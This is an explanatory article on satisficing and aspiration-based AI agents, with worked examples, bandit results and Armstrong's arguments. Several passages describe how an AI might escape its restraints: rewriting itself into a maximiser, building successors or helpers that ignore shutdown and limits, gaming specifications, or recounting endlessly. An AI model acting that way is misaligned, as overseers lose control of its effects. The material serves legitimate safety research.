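# Satisficing and aspiration-based AI agents: stopping at a threshold or aiming for a range

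## What it means to aim for enough

Satisficing agents and aspiration-based agents are two designs for artificial agents that do not maximize their objective. A satisficing agent has an objective for which more is better, but it accepts any plan that reaches a set value. An aspiration-based agent aims for a target value or range of some measured quantity, and more of that quantity is not presumed to be better. AI safety researchers study both designs because the usual kind of agent, which looks for the plan with the highest numerical score, can do serious harm when the score is slightly wrong. Researchers still disagree about how much of that harm either design prevents, and under what conditions.

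### Maximisers and proxies

A maximiser is an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted value of its objective and carries it out. The definition requires the search because any behaviour, even sitting idle, maximises some function that an observer could write down afterwards. Without this requirement, every object would count as a maximiser.

Strictly speaking, a maximiser chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, possibly at random with stated probabilities. "If it rains, take the bus; otherwise toss a coin between walking and cycling" is a policy. Since the results are usually uncertain, the agent compares policies by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a one-in-four chance of eight apples, and otherwise none, has an expected value of two apples, although the actual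 result is always eight or none.

People can seldom write down what they want as a number, so they give the agent a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for it. In an invented example, a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so she rewards staff for the number of calls they close. At first, each employee closes 6 calls an hour and solves 5 problems. With the reward, they waste less time, closing 10 calls an hour and solving 8 problems. Then some of them notice that hanging up also closes a call, and they start closing 20 calls an hour but solving only 3 problems.

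The proxy rose throughout, while the number of solved problems rose and then fell below where it began. The increase from 10 calls to 20 is an example of over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the outcome people actually want gets worse. The increase from 6 to 10 was worthwhile, so ignoring the proxy would also have been a mistake. The manager would like everyone to stop near 10, but she can see only the number of calls, which keeps rising.

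### Simon's satisficer

The idea of settling for enough was first used in the literature to describe people. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, Simon, who trained in political science and won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, thought that people could not act as economists assumed, because information about the alternatives is costly and nobody can foresee the consequences of many decisions anyway.

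Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sets out what the standard theory requires. The chooser must assign a definite pay-off to every possible outcome and rank all the pay-offs. In versions that average over chance, the chooser must also know the probabilities. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, in any complex choice. He proposed instead a scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold the "aspiration level", a term he took from psychology.

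Simon himself raised the obvious objection that a rational owner would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both clear the threshold. He answered that offers on a house often arrive one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so there may not be two offers to compare. He added that if extra money matters less and less as the price rises, a scale with a single step may be a fair approximation to the owner's real preferences. Neither answer implies that the higher price is worse, so an owner who follows Simon's rule will take the $25,000 offer if it comes first.

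Aiming for enough can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game positions in chess. He estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. These are rough estimates from two positions, and the method depends on there being enough clearly won positions to find. Still, they show why a human player would search this way.

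Simon worked out the ideal threshold for the house sale. An owner who knew the probability of every future offer should set today's threshold at the average price she could expect if she waited and set her later thresholds the same way. If that price is $15,000, she should refuse $14,900 and accept $15,100. But this calculation requires almost complete information about future offers, and owners use a threshold partly because they lack that information. Simon supposed that a real owner would start with a rather high price, watch the offers and adjust.

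Simon let the threshold move with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering it is useful because some option will eventually count as satisfactory. A more persistent chooser might instead keep the threshold fixed and widen the search. He also allowed for several thresholds. A person comparing two jobs on salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for the three, but can set a minimum for each and take a job that meets them all.

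Simon introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956, not in the 1955 paper. The 1956 paper turned from the chooser to the chooser's surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, ranks the structure of those surroundings among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about limited rationality. The house sale shows why they matter. A rule of taking the first satisfactory offer has a definite meaning when offers arrive one at a time, but when a hundred options are available at once, it doesn't specify which one the chooser will look at first.

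### From saving effort to limiting damage

Simon's satisficer stops because further thought takes time and effort. If thinking took neither, the satisficer would lose its main reason to stop. AI safety researchers worry about an agent in roughly that position, which could easily find the maximum but should not pursue it.

According to SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, a satisficer stops short of the maximum because its objective leaves out some of what matters. Going all the way would cause harm that the objective does not list. In the call centre, this would mean capping the number of closed calls, on the suspicion that the last ten would be closed by bad means.

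Satisficing can be meant to save effort or to limit damage, and these aims call for different agents. An agent meant only to save effort can carry out the first acceptable plan it finds. That plan may be extreme and harmful, so limiting damage depends heavily on which acceptable plan the agent carries out. Much of the argument over satisficing in AI safety comes from using a rule designed to save effort as a way to limit damage.

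Four members of the SatisfIA project, including Heitzig, argue against maximising in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). They point out that many tasks are hard to capture in a single number, and that human preferences are hard to learn and hard to combine across people who want different things. A maximiser with a faulty objective is then prone to specification gaming, which means achieving a high score in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. They also appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

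The project therefore adopts a strict rule that a highly capable AI should not maximise any function of the state of the world, however carefully people chose it. The team offers this rule as a working hypothesis and has not shown that every such function would be dangerous.

SatisfIA considers satisficing insufficient because a satisficer still has an objective of which more is better, and Goodhart's law still applies to it. The project would rather give an agent a range to aim for, such as asking a climate-managing system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP. This seems to only partly solve the problem, because a range for a measured temperature is also a target placed on a measure, and an agent could bring the reading into range by tampering with the thermometers. But the range does remove any reason to push the reading further once it is inside.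 It also leaves the agent many ways of succeeding, and the project wants to use that freedom to pick safer ones.

### Three meanings of "aspiration"

In Simon's work, an aspiration is a single pay-off threshold that an agent tries to reach or exceed. Later economists kept the term and built theories of learning on how the threshold changes, which Simon had left vague.

*Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) treats an aspiration as an adjustable benchmark. In its account, firms keep searching for improvements until their performance reaches a level that depends on their own past results and those of their competitors. That level rises as the competitors improve. In the simulations, an agent might aspire to be among the top 10% of performers while refusing any step that would put it in the bottom 15%.

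An aspiration level that changes over time can even lead an agent to maximise. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study a decision maker who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Almost always, the new aspiration is an average of the old one and the best average result so far. Occasionally, but infinitely often, the decision maker instead sets it a fixed amount above that best average. In the long run, such a learner chooses only options that maximise expected utility. Designers who hope to make an AI agent safer with a threshold should therefore consider how the threshold changes, because one that is repeatedly raised above the agent's best results may eventually fail to restrain it.

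SatisfIA uses "aspiration" to mean a constraint on an evaluation metric, which is a quantity that the task concerns, with no assumption that more is better. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, an online post from the project, gives the examples of global mean temperature and a client's body mass, neither of which anyone would want to maximize. A metric's Total is the sum of its changes over one task. An aspiration is the set of acceptable values for the expected Total, which can be a single value, an interval or, when there are several metrics, a convex set.

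A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The property is convenient here because an agent that chooses at random between two acceptable plans gets, on average, a result somewhere on the line between theirs, and this result is then acceptable too. Dima and colleagues give a shopping list as an example: ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro apiece. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a cost of *c* euros, the aspiration is

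{(*o*, *a*, *c*) : *o*, *a* ≥ 0; *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10}.

The set includes ten oranges for nine euros but not eleven for the same price, even though most shoppers would call eleven the better bargain.

### The apple market

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* also describes a smaller shopping trip, which is enough to show how the designs differ. A household's AI butler starts at home and can stay there, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always gets it there. The bus gets it there with probability 2/3; otherwise the market has closed and the butler comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples each. If the butler never chooses at random, it has five plans.

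| Plan | Expected apples | At least 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | No |
| Take the bus, buy three | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | No |
| Walk, buy three | 3 | Yes |
| Take the bus, buy six | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | Yes |
| Walk, buy six | 6 | Yes |

So walking allows any expected number from 3 to 6, depending on what the butler does at the market, and taking the bus allows any from 2 to 4.

The post describes a household that shops for apples every week. It eats about 21 a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with *x* apples in stock it asks for 21 + (5 − *x*). The household can aim for an expected number because good and bad weeks roughly cancel out, provided the apples keep well and single trips don't vary too much. At the little market with its packs of three, the expected number to use is 2.5.

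A maximiser walks and buys six apples. A satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 expected apples may do the same, because its instruction doesn't penalise exceeding the threshold. It may just as well walk and buy three, or take the bus and buy six, since the threshold doesn't determine which of these it chooses.

If the butler is instead told to make the expected number of apples equal to 2.5, it has to choose between plans at random, because none of the five plans meets the target by itself. If it walks and buys three apples with probability 5/6, and stays at home with probability 1/6, the expected number is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The instruction constrains only the average, so walking and buying six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise staying at home would also meet it. But the butler can't walk and buy six every time, as the satisficer could, because that overshoots by 3.5 apples. It also can't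 stay at home every time.

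## How a satisficing agent stops

Writers on AI safety use the word "satisficer" for three different rules. Under one rule, the agent goes through its options in order and takes the first that reaches the threshold. Under another, it accepts any policy whose expected value reaches the threshold. Under a third, it maximises an objective that stops rising at the threshold. In the apple market, the butler can make different trips depending on the rule, and each rule can fail in a different way.

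### Taking the first option that passes

Simon's homeowner, who takes the first satisfactory offer, follows the simplest rule. If *v* is the value of an option and *s* is the threshold, an agent that considers options *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, in that order, carries out option *a*ₖ, where

*k* = min{*i* : *v*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ *s*}.

Suppose the butler has a threshold of 2.5 expected apples and considers staying at home, then taking the bus to buy three apples, then walking to buy three. It rejects the first two plans, walks and buys three, and never considers the six-apple plans. If it considers the bus plans first, it rejects buying three and takes the bus to buy six. If it starts with the largest purchase, it walks and buys six, as a maximiser would.

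When the order is random, the butler is equally likely to find any of the three acceptable plans first, so it gets (3 + 4 + 6)/3 ≈ 4.3 apples on average, well above its threshold. It saves effort because it evaluates only 1.5 plans on average, while a maximiser has to evaluate all five.

Predicting what a maximiser will do usually requires knowing only the problem, but predicting what this satisficer will do also requires knowing how it searches. A designer who controls the search order can take advantage of this. If the butler always considers doing nothing first and then increasingly drastic plans, it will settle on a mild plan whenever one is good enough. But the designer then needs a sound ranking of plans from mild to drastic, and the agent's safety depends much more on that ranking than on the threshold.

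### Accepting any policy with a high enough average

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used a different definition in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer is content with any policy π for which

E[*U* | π] ≥ *s*,

where *U* is its utility, meaning the value of its objective, and E stands for the expected value. In his example, utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it is content. It has no reason to build more, or to keep counting the ones it has.

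The butler can likewise carry out any of its three acceptable plans, or choose at random between plans in any way that averages at least 2.5 apples. Since only the average matters, a small chance of a large gain can be enough. Suppose a stall sells raffle tickets with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 3,000 apples. A ticket gives an expected three apples, so buying one is acceptable, even though the household will almost certainly get nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of 10 paperclips.

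It is also unclear what the agent should do after bad news. Taking the bus to buy six apples has an expected value of 4, so the butler may board. If it then finds the market closed, the expected value drops to zero. Another commenter pointed out that if the agent were required to keep the expected value above the threshold after reaching it, the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off at that point, because it would then learn nothing that could lower its estimate.

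### What decides between acceptable policies

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 and argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of at least 0.5 and can press a button after one minute to make a paperclip. Pressing the button meets this threshold, but the agent could do almost anything during the minute before. It could wait, write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, or break out and send a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button.

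All of these satisfy the agent equally well. Nothing in the definition makes a satisficer do only the minimum required, although people tend to imagine that it will. A designer who wants that behaviour has to add it.

A satisficer therefore needs a tie-breaker, a rule for choosing among acceptable policies. A maximiser needs one too, but only when several policies tie for the best, which is rare. Here is what the butler does under four tie-breakers, if it considers only its five basic plans:

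| Tie-breaker | What the butler does |
|---|---|
| Most expected apples | Walks and buys six |
| Fewest expected apples | Walks and buys three |
| Least walking | Takes the bus and buys six |
| Pick at random | Any of these, each with probability 1/3 |

The threshold is the same in every row, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the tie-breaker. The first tie-breaker turns the satisficer back into a maximiser.

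One commenter on the 2011 post suspected that defining "safe" for a satisficer would be about as hard as writing a safe utility function. This may be too pessimistic, since a tie-breaker only has to steer the agent away from harmful plans, and there may be many harmless ones left. But an agent that searches a huge number of plans for the best tie-breaker score is again maximizing a proxy. Choosing at random avoids that search, but it is only as safe as the set of plans the agent draws from. A quantilizer therefore starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, ranks those actions by the objective, and picks at random from the top fraction.

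Another commenter suggested giving the agent many thresholds. The things people care about tend to be connected, so an agent that has to bring hundreds of them up to a decent level might find it hard to do so while ruining everything else. For the butler, limits on spending and time away from home would rule out some bad trips. But something unconnected with anything on the list would still have no protection.

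Requiring the average of the smallest surplus to stay above zero is stricter than setting a separate threshold for each average, though a reply to this suggestion claimed that the several thresholds amount to this single one. Suppose the household wants at least one apple and one pear on average, and the butler tosses a coin to choose between two apples and two pears. Both averages are met, but every toss leaves one fruit short by one, so the smallest surplus is always −1 and an agent with the combined threshold would reject the coin toss.

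### Maximising a capped utility

Armstrong distinguished his satisficer from an agent with a capped utility, which is an objective that stops rising above a fixed value but is still maximised. Such an agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[min(*U*, *s*)].

The agent applies the cap to each possible result before averaging. If the butler counts no more than 2.5 apples, winning 3,000 in the raffle counts as only 2.5, and the ticket's expected value falls from 3 to 0.0025. The cap also changes how the ordinary plans compare.

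| Plan | Expected apples | Expected apples, counting at most 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus, buy three | 2 | 1.67 |
| Walk, buy three | 3 | 2.5 |
| Take the bus, buy six | 4 | 1.67 |
| Walk, buy six | 6 | 2.5 |

Taking the bus to buy six apples passes Armstrong's test, but the capped butler rejects this plan because extra apples on good days no longer make up for the days when the market is closed. The butler has to walk, and it is indifferent between buying three apples and buying six.

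That indifference disappears once something can go wrong on the way home. Suppose each pack has a 10% chance of spoiling, independently of the others. The butler has a 90% chance of bringing back enough apples with one pack and a 99% chance with two, so it now strictly prefers to buy six apples. If the market sold a third pack, the butler would buy that too, because it would raise the chance to 99.9%. Each pack adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so a butler with no other goal will buy every pack it can.

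The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this argument to very capable AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined telling an AI to make one million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI, he argued, "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". Its memory could be wrong, or it could have miscounted. Counting again or building better counting equipment therefore has a higher expected utility than halting. Bostrom called the result infrastructure profusion. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, Katja Grace gives a version with only ten paperclips, which shows that even a very small target doesn't remove the problem.

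The arithmetic is the same as for the spoiled apples. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose each recount finds and repairs 90% of the remaining errors. If the agent begins 99% sure of success, one recount makes it 99.9% sure and raises its expected utility by 0.009. The next raises it by 0.0009, and the one after that by 0.00009. Together the gains can't exceed 0.01, but the agent compares each one with the gain from stopping, which is zero.

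This argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent values. If every recount reduced utility by 0.001 units, the agent would recount once and stop, because a second recount would add less utility than it took away. Bostrom allowed for such exceptions, and thought the AI might stop if it had a special kind of motivation system or if its goal penalised plans with excessively wide effects on the world. The designer then has to set the right penalties for those effects. An agent penalised only for using electricity would still ignore any damage that took little electricity to cause.

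A deadline also helps an agent stop. If the goal is to have ten paperclips at noon, nothing the agent does in the afternoon can affect whether it succeeded, though it may still spend the whole morning making sure of the count. Grace notes that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable relative to working directly on the task.

One reader of Grace's summary proposed letting the agent settle for being 89 to 95% certain. This puts a threshold on the probability of success, and it ends the checking because the agent has nothing left to gain at 95%. It also rules out the raffle, since a butler that needs a 90% chance of at least three apples can't rely on a ticket or on the bus. But a threshold on probability brings back Armstrong's problem of undefined behaviour, so the butler can do anything on its walk. Under each of these rules, the agent either keeps improving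 its chances or has no reason to prefer one acceptable plan to another.

### When the threshold is out of reach

So far the butler has known how many apples to expect from each plan. An agent that must learn this from experience may start with a threshold that none of its options can reach. Researchers study this case with the multi-armed bandit, a model in which a player chooses among slot machines, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. At each step the player pulls one arm and receives a random reward.

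The player's regret is the total amount by which the arms it pulls fall short, on average, of the best arm. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, instead measure the shortfall below a threshold. If μ is the average reward of the arm pulled, each pull adds

max{*s* − μ, 0}

to what they call satisficing regret. Suppose three arms average 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.6. Pulling the middle arm adds 0.2 to the ordinary regret but nothing to the satisficing regret. Pulling the worst arm adds 0.5 to the ordinary regret and 0.2 to the satisficing regret.

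Their algorithm, SAT-UCB, pulls each arm once and then repeats the following procedure:

1. If any arm's observed average is at least *s*, pull one of those arms.
2. Otherwise, give each arm an optimistic estimate, which is its observed average plus a margin that generally gets smaller the more often the player pulls it. If any optimistic estimate reaches *s*, choose at random among those arms.
3. If none does, pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. This is what UCB1, a standard maximising algorithm, does at every step.

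If at least one arm is better than the threshold, the total satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. For each arm below the threshold, let Δ be the amount by which it falls short, and let *D* be the amount by which the best arm exceeds the threshold. The limit is the sum, over all the arms below the threshold, of

Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/*D*².

In the example with three arms, only the worst arm is below the threshold of 0.6, and the limit is about 26. If the player raises the threshold to 0.85, two arms fall below it and the best arm exceeds it by only 0.05. The limit then rises to about 1,700. These are worst-case guarantees, and Michel and colleagues don't know whether the term containing *D* is unavoidable. Still, a threshold just below the best option may be much harder to learn to meet than one well below it.

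If every arm is below the threshold, satisficing regret has to grow with every pull. SAT-UCB then mostly reaches step 3 and behaves like UCB1. Its ordinary regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, so it pulls the best arm nearly all the time. This is good for someone who wants high rewards, but a problem for a designer who chose a satisficer to avoid maximising, because setting the threshold too high can make the agent maximise anyway.

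Michel and colleagues tested SAT-UCB on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, which four arms met, its satisficing regret levelled off, while UCB1 kept trying arms below the threshold. With an unreachable threshold of 1, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1, especially early on, when it explored more at random. SAT-UCB+, a simplified version without the random step, did better than SAT-UCB in the experiments, but the researchers couldn't prove the same guarantee for it.

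Satisficing also limits how much checking a player needs to do. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, considered a player that only needs to be reasonably confident that an arm meets the threshold. They found that its expected regret can stay bounded, whereas a maximiser's must keep growing. In a later version, they claimed that satisficing regret must grow logarithmically too. According to Michel and colleagues, the proof wrongly assumed that the player has to identify every satisfactory arm, when one is enough.

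A satisficing algorithm can contain a maximising one. In each round, the method in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) runs a standard learning algorithm for a limited time to find a candidate arm, pulls that arm repeatedly, and then tests whether the evidence supports keeping it. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies the same three steps to problems where each pull also draws on a limited budget.

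Not every satisficing algorithm turns into a maximiser when its threshold is too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It gives each option the score

(share of past trials) × (observed average − *s*)

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the butler has walked for six apples on 90 of its last 100 trips and for three on the other 10, and ignore its other plans for now. With a threshold of 5, buying six scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and buying three scores 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so it keeps buying six. With a threshold of 7, the scores are 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The butler now buys three, because it has tried that plan less often and the shortfall therefore counts for less.

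As the butler buys three apples more often, that plan's score falls until buying six looks better again, so the butler never stops switching. With all five plans available and a threshold of 7, it would in the long run walk for six apples about 52% of the time and stay at home about 7% of the time. It would keep returning to plans despite ample evidence that they were worse.

Shinriki and colleagues saw the effect in 1,000 simulations with eight arms that each gave a reward of 0 or 1. When they set the threshold halfway between the two best arms, the rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. Only the best arm meets that threshold, so satisficing is the same as maximising in this case. To set it, the designer has to know roughly how good the two best arms are. When the researchers set the threshold to 1, the rule kept exploring and regret grew linearly.

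They also tested a version that lowers the threshold based on its observations, much as Simon supposed a homeowner would. This version did better than SAT-UCB+ even when its threshold started at 1. It has no proven guarantee, and it lowers the threshold only to a point above the best average observed so far. Lowering the threshold this way therefore reduces wasted exploration by steering the player towards the best arm, which is more useful for earning rewards than for restraining an agent.

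### Golden Handcuffs

A bad choice in a bandit problem only loses the agent some reward, but in other settings an agent that keeps trying unfamiliar options because its reward is below its threshold could do something irreversible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes the opposite response to a low value. Its agent maximises expected reward, but must hand control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI system, when its estimate of future reward falls too low.

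The designers base the agent on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, gives simpler models more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent believe that rewards could be as low as −*L*, for some large number *L*. After long experience of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar situations are safe. In an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out a reward of −*L*, so it has little to gain and a lot to lose, which is where its name comes from.

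At each step the agent estimates *V*, the average future reward it expects if it acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. If *V* ≤ −1, a mentor chooses the action for that step. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that it will receive −*L* for ever, and otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1. Then

*V* = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*,

so the mentor takes over when *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough.

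Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step *t*, if no mentor is already in control, a random takeover starts with probability *t*^(−1/3), and later takeovers last longer. The share of steps spent on these takeovers approaches zero, but this can take a very long time. The length of a takeover depends on γ, the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With γ = 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

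Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. More precisely, the number of exceptions in the first *T* steps grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. This requires the true rewards never to be negative and the agent's set of models to include the true environment. Under the same conditions, the expected number of steps at which *V* falls to −1 or below is at most

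*L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*),

where *w* is the weight that the agent gave to the true environment at the start. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, though it can be large. With *L* = 999, γ = 0.99 and *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it's about seven million steps.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program could recognise from the record of what the agent has done and observed. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that can always tell whether such an event has just happened. There is a constant *C* such that, if

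*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

the maximising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has done so. If the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, and a short enough program can recognise it, the agent won't cause it either.

The proof relies on the agent considering every computable model. One model behaves exactly like the world the agent has seen so far until the event first happens, and then gives a reward of −*L* for ever. No past observation can count against this model, because the event hasn't happened yet. The model starts with a reasonable weight, because the program that recognises the event is short. If *L* is large enough, an action that would cause the event brings *V* down to −1 or below. The maximising part acts only when its best action keeps *V* above −1, so it won't choose that action.

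Every extra bit needed to describe the catastrophe doubles the *L* required for this protection, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an *L* about a million times as large. A larger *L* makes the agent more cautious about everything new, including harmless things. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve a result that its mentors can't. The agent as defined is also impossible to compute, and they report no experiments with an approximation. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor that took over afterwards might be powerless to stop it.

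## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Satisficers, too, may produce successors that lack their restraints. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could make itself a maximiser, and in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that this will often be its easiest plan.

### The argument for rewriting

Armstrong's argument has four steps:

1. A maximiser of *U* always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while an equally able satisficer sometimes makes another. So E[*U* | a maximiser of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U* | a satisficer of *U* exists].
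2. If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the work to that.
3. For an agent built to improve itself, the rewrite may be simple and the original plan complicated. Rewriting is then the easier route.
4. Designers should therefore assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless they have programmed exceedingly good rules against the rewrite.

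Armstrong allowed one exception to the first step, because other agents might punish maximisers. Suppose a maximiser could make 100 paperclips, but people would switch it off 95% of the time before it made any. It would make five on average, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine would have to find another plan.

The first two steps show only that the satisficer may rewrite itself. With a threshold of 2.5 expected apples, the butler would get enough by becoming a maximiser, but also by staying as it is. As Armstrong put it formally in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), if a policy reaches the threshold, so does any policy with higher expected utility. A satisficer would therefore accept a maximiser's choice whenever it would accept any policy at all, but a maximiser would often reject a satisficer's choice.

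The preference has to come from the third step, which appeals to ease. But ease will lead the satisficer to choose the rewrite only if its tie-breaker or search order favours simple plans and rewriting is simple. Rewriting may be simple for a program with its threshold written on one line, which the agent could delete. An agent whose behaviour comes from training might have to train a new system, and could find it hard to make that system pursue *U*.

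One commenter asked why a satisficer with a high enough expected utility wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. He added that if staying were always enough, the agent would never get anything done. This seems to treat staying a satisficer as the same thing as doing nothing, but an agent can act while remaining a satisficer, as the butler could by walking to the market.

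### When a satisficer needs to change

Another commenter described an admittedly contrived case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they meet her threshold, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

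Armstrong added the case to his post. The case shows that a satisficer can prefer to change, but Sally only has to become an agent that refuses 9 paperclips. Raising her threshold to 10 would work just as well and would leave her a satisficer.

Sally's trouble comes from deciding one step at a time. If she could choose a whole policy before the toss and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the first offer. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole policies already behaves like a maximiser, at least in many situations. In Sally's game it does, because 9 is the highest expected utility available. If the threshold were 8.75, she could plan to refuse the first offer only half the time and still meet it. Someone else replied that, in general, a satisficer choosing whole policies can still use its tie-breaker when several policies meet the threshold.

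Armstrong also suggested that a satisficer with limited foresight might become a maximiser as a precaution, because it couldn't be sure of working out the right policy for every situation in advance. This may be a more realistic worry than the game show example, although a satisficer could instead aim somewhat above its threshold.

### The objection from capped utility

One commenter objected instead that Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. If being satisfied matters to the agent, the commenter argued, it belongs in the utility function. Otherwise the agent is like a supposedly honest man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law only until he finds a way to stop it applying to him. The commenter said that if the agent's utility stopped rising at 9, it would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser.

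Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser already, so only a dispute about words was left, and the commenter agreed.

However, the two kinds of agent would accept different successors. Suppose the choice is between ten paperclips for certain and an even chance of 30 or none. An uncapped maximiser gambles, because the gamble averages 15. If paperclips beyond the ninth don't count, the gamble is worth 4.5 and the certain ten are worth 9, so an agent with a capped utility would lose by leaving this decision to an uncapped maximiser. Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble, since 15 is above its threshold. But the capped agent would be willing to build another maximiser of the same capped utility, and that successor would have the same reason to keep recounting its paperclips.

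### Helpers that keep running

One commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising machine to help it. This is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, but the machine may keep gathering resources unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its goal. The commenter had discussed this in a 2009 essay, apparently Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence*, which considers how to build a superintelligent agent that doesn't object to being switched off.

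This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions. The satisficer doesn't have to be able to change its own program, so locking the program wouldn't prevent this, and the helper doesn't have to be a maximiser. Another commenter imagined a paperclip machine that copies itself, which would be extremely dangerous even if it were nothing like a maximiser. Suppose the machine makes one paperclip and one copy of itself each day, and every copy does the same. The satisficer may be satisfied as soon as it switches on the first machine, but the total passes 9 paperclips on the fourth day and a billion on the thirtieth.

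Armstrong argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that helpers are a general problem, because a restriction on an agent usually doesn't bind anything the agent builds. An AI with a limit on its computing time can start a second program without one, and an AI that wants to switch itself off after finishing its task has no reason to switch off its helpers.

A designer could try to forbid helpers, but would first have to define them. Armstrong asked whether the definition should include a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best attempt defined a helper as an intelligence that plans and reacts to events. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future, so if its effect would be small, something is probably there to deflect it. But an agent could build helpers that avoid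 reacting in the way the definition specifies.

A reader suggested keeping the AI away from its own source code. Armstrong agreed this was possible but called it one more thing that could fail, since a world that has built one AI will have plenty of tools for building others. He thought limiting the AI's influence on the world was more promising, because the limit would also apply to influence through helpers. Any gap in the definition of influence would still be dangerous if the AI had helpers.

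### A satisficer that makes a poor ally

Armstrong had tried to describe such a limited agent earlier that year, in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015). In that paper he used "satisficer" informally to mean an agent that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the world. Its threshold would depend on how hard the goal was to achieve.

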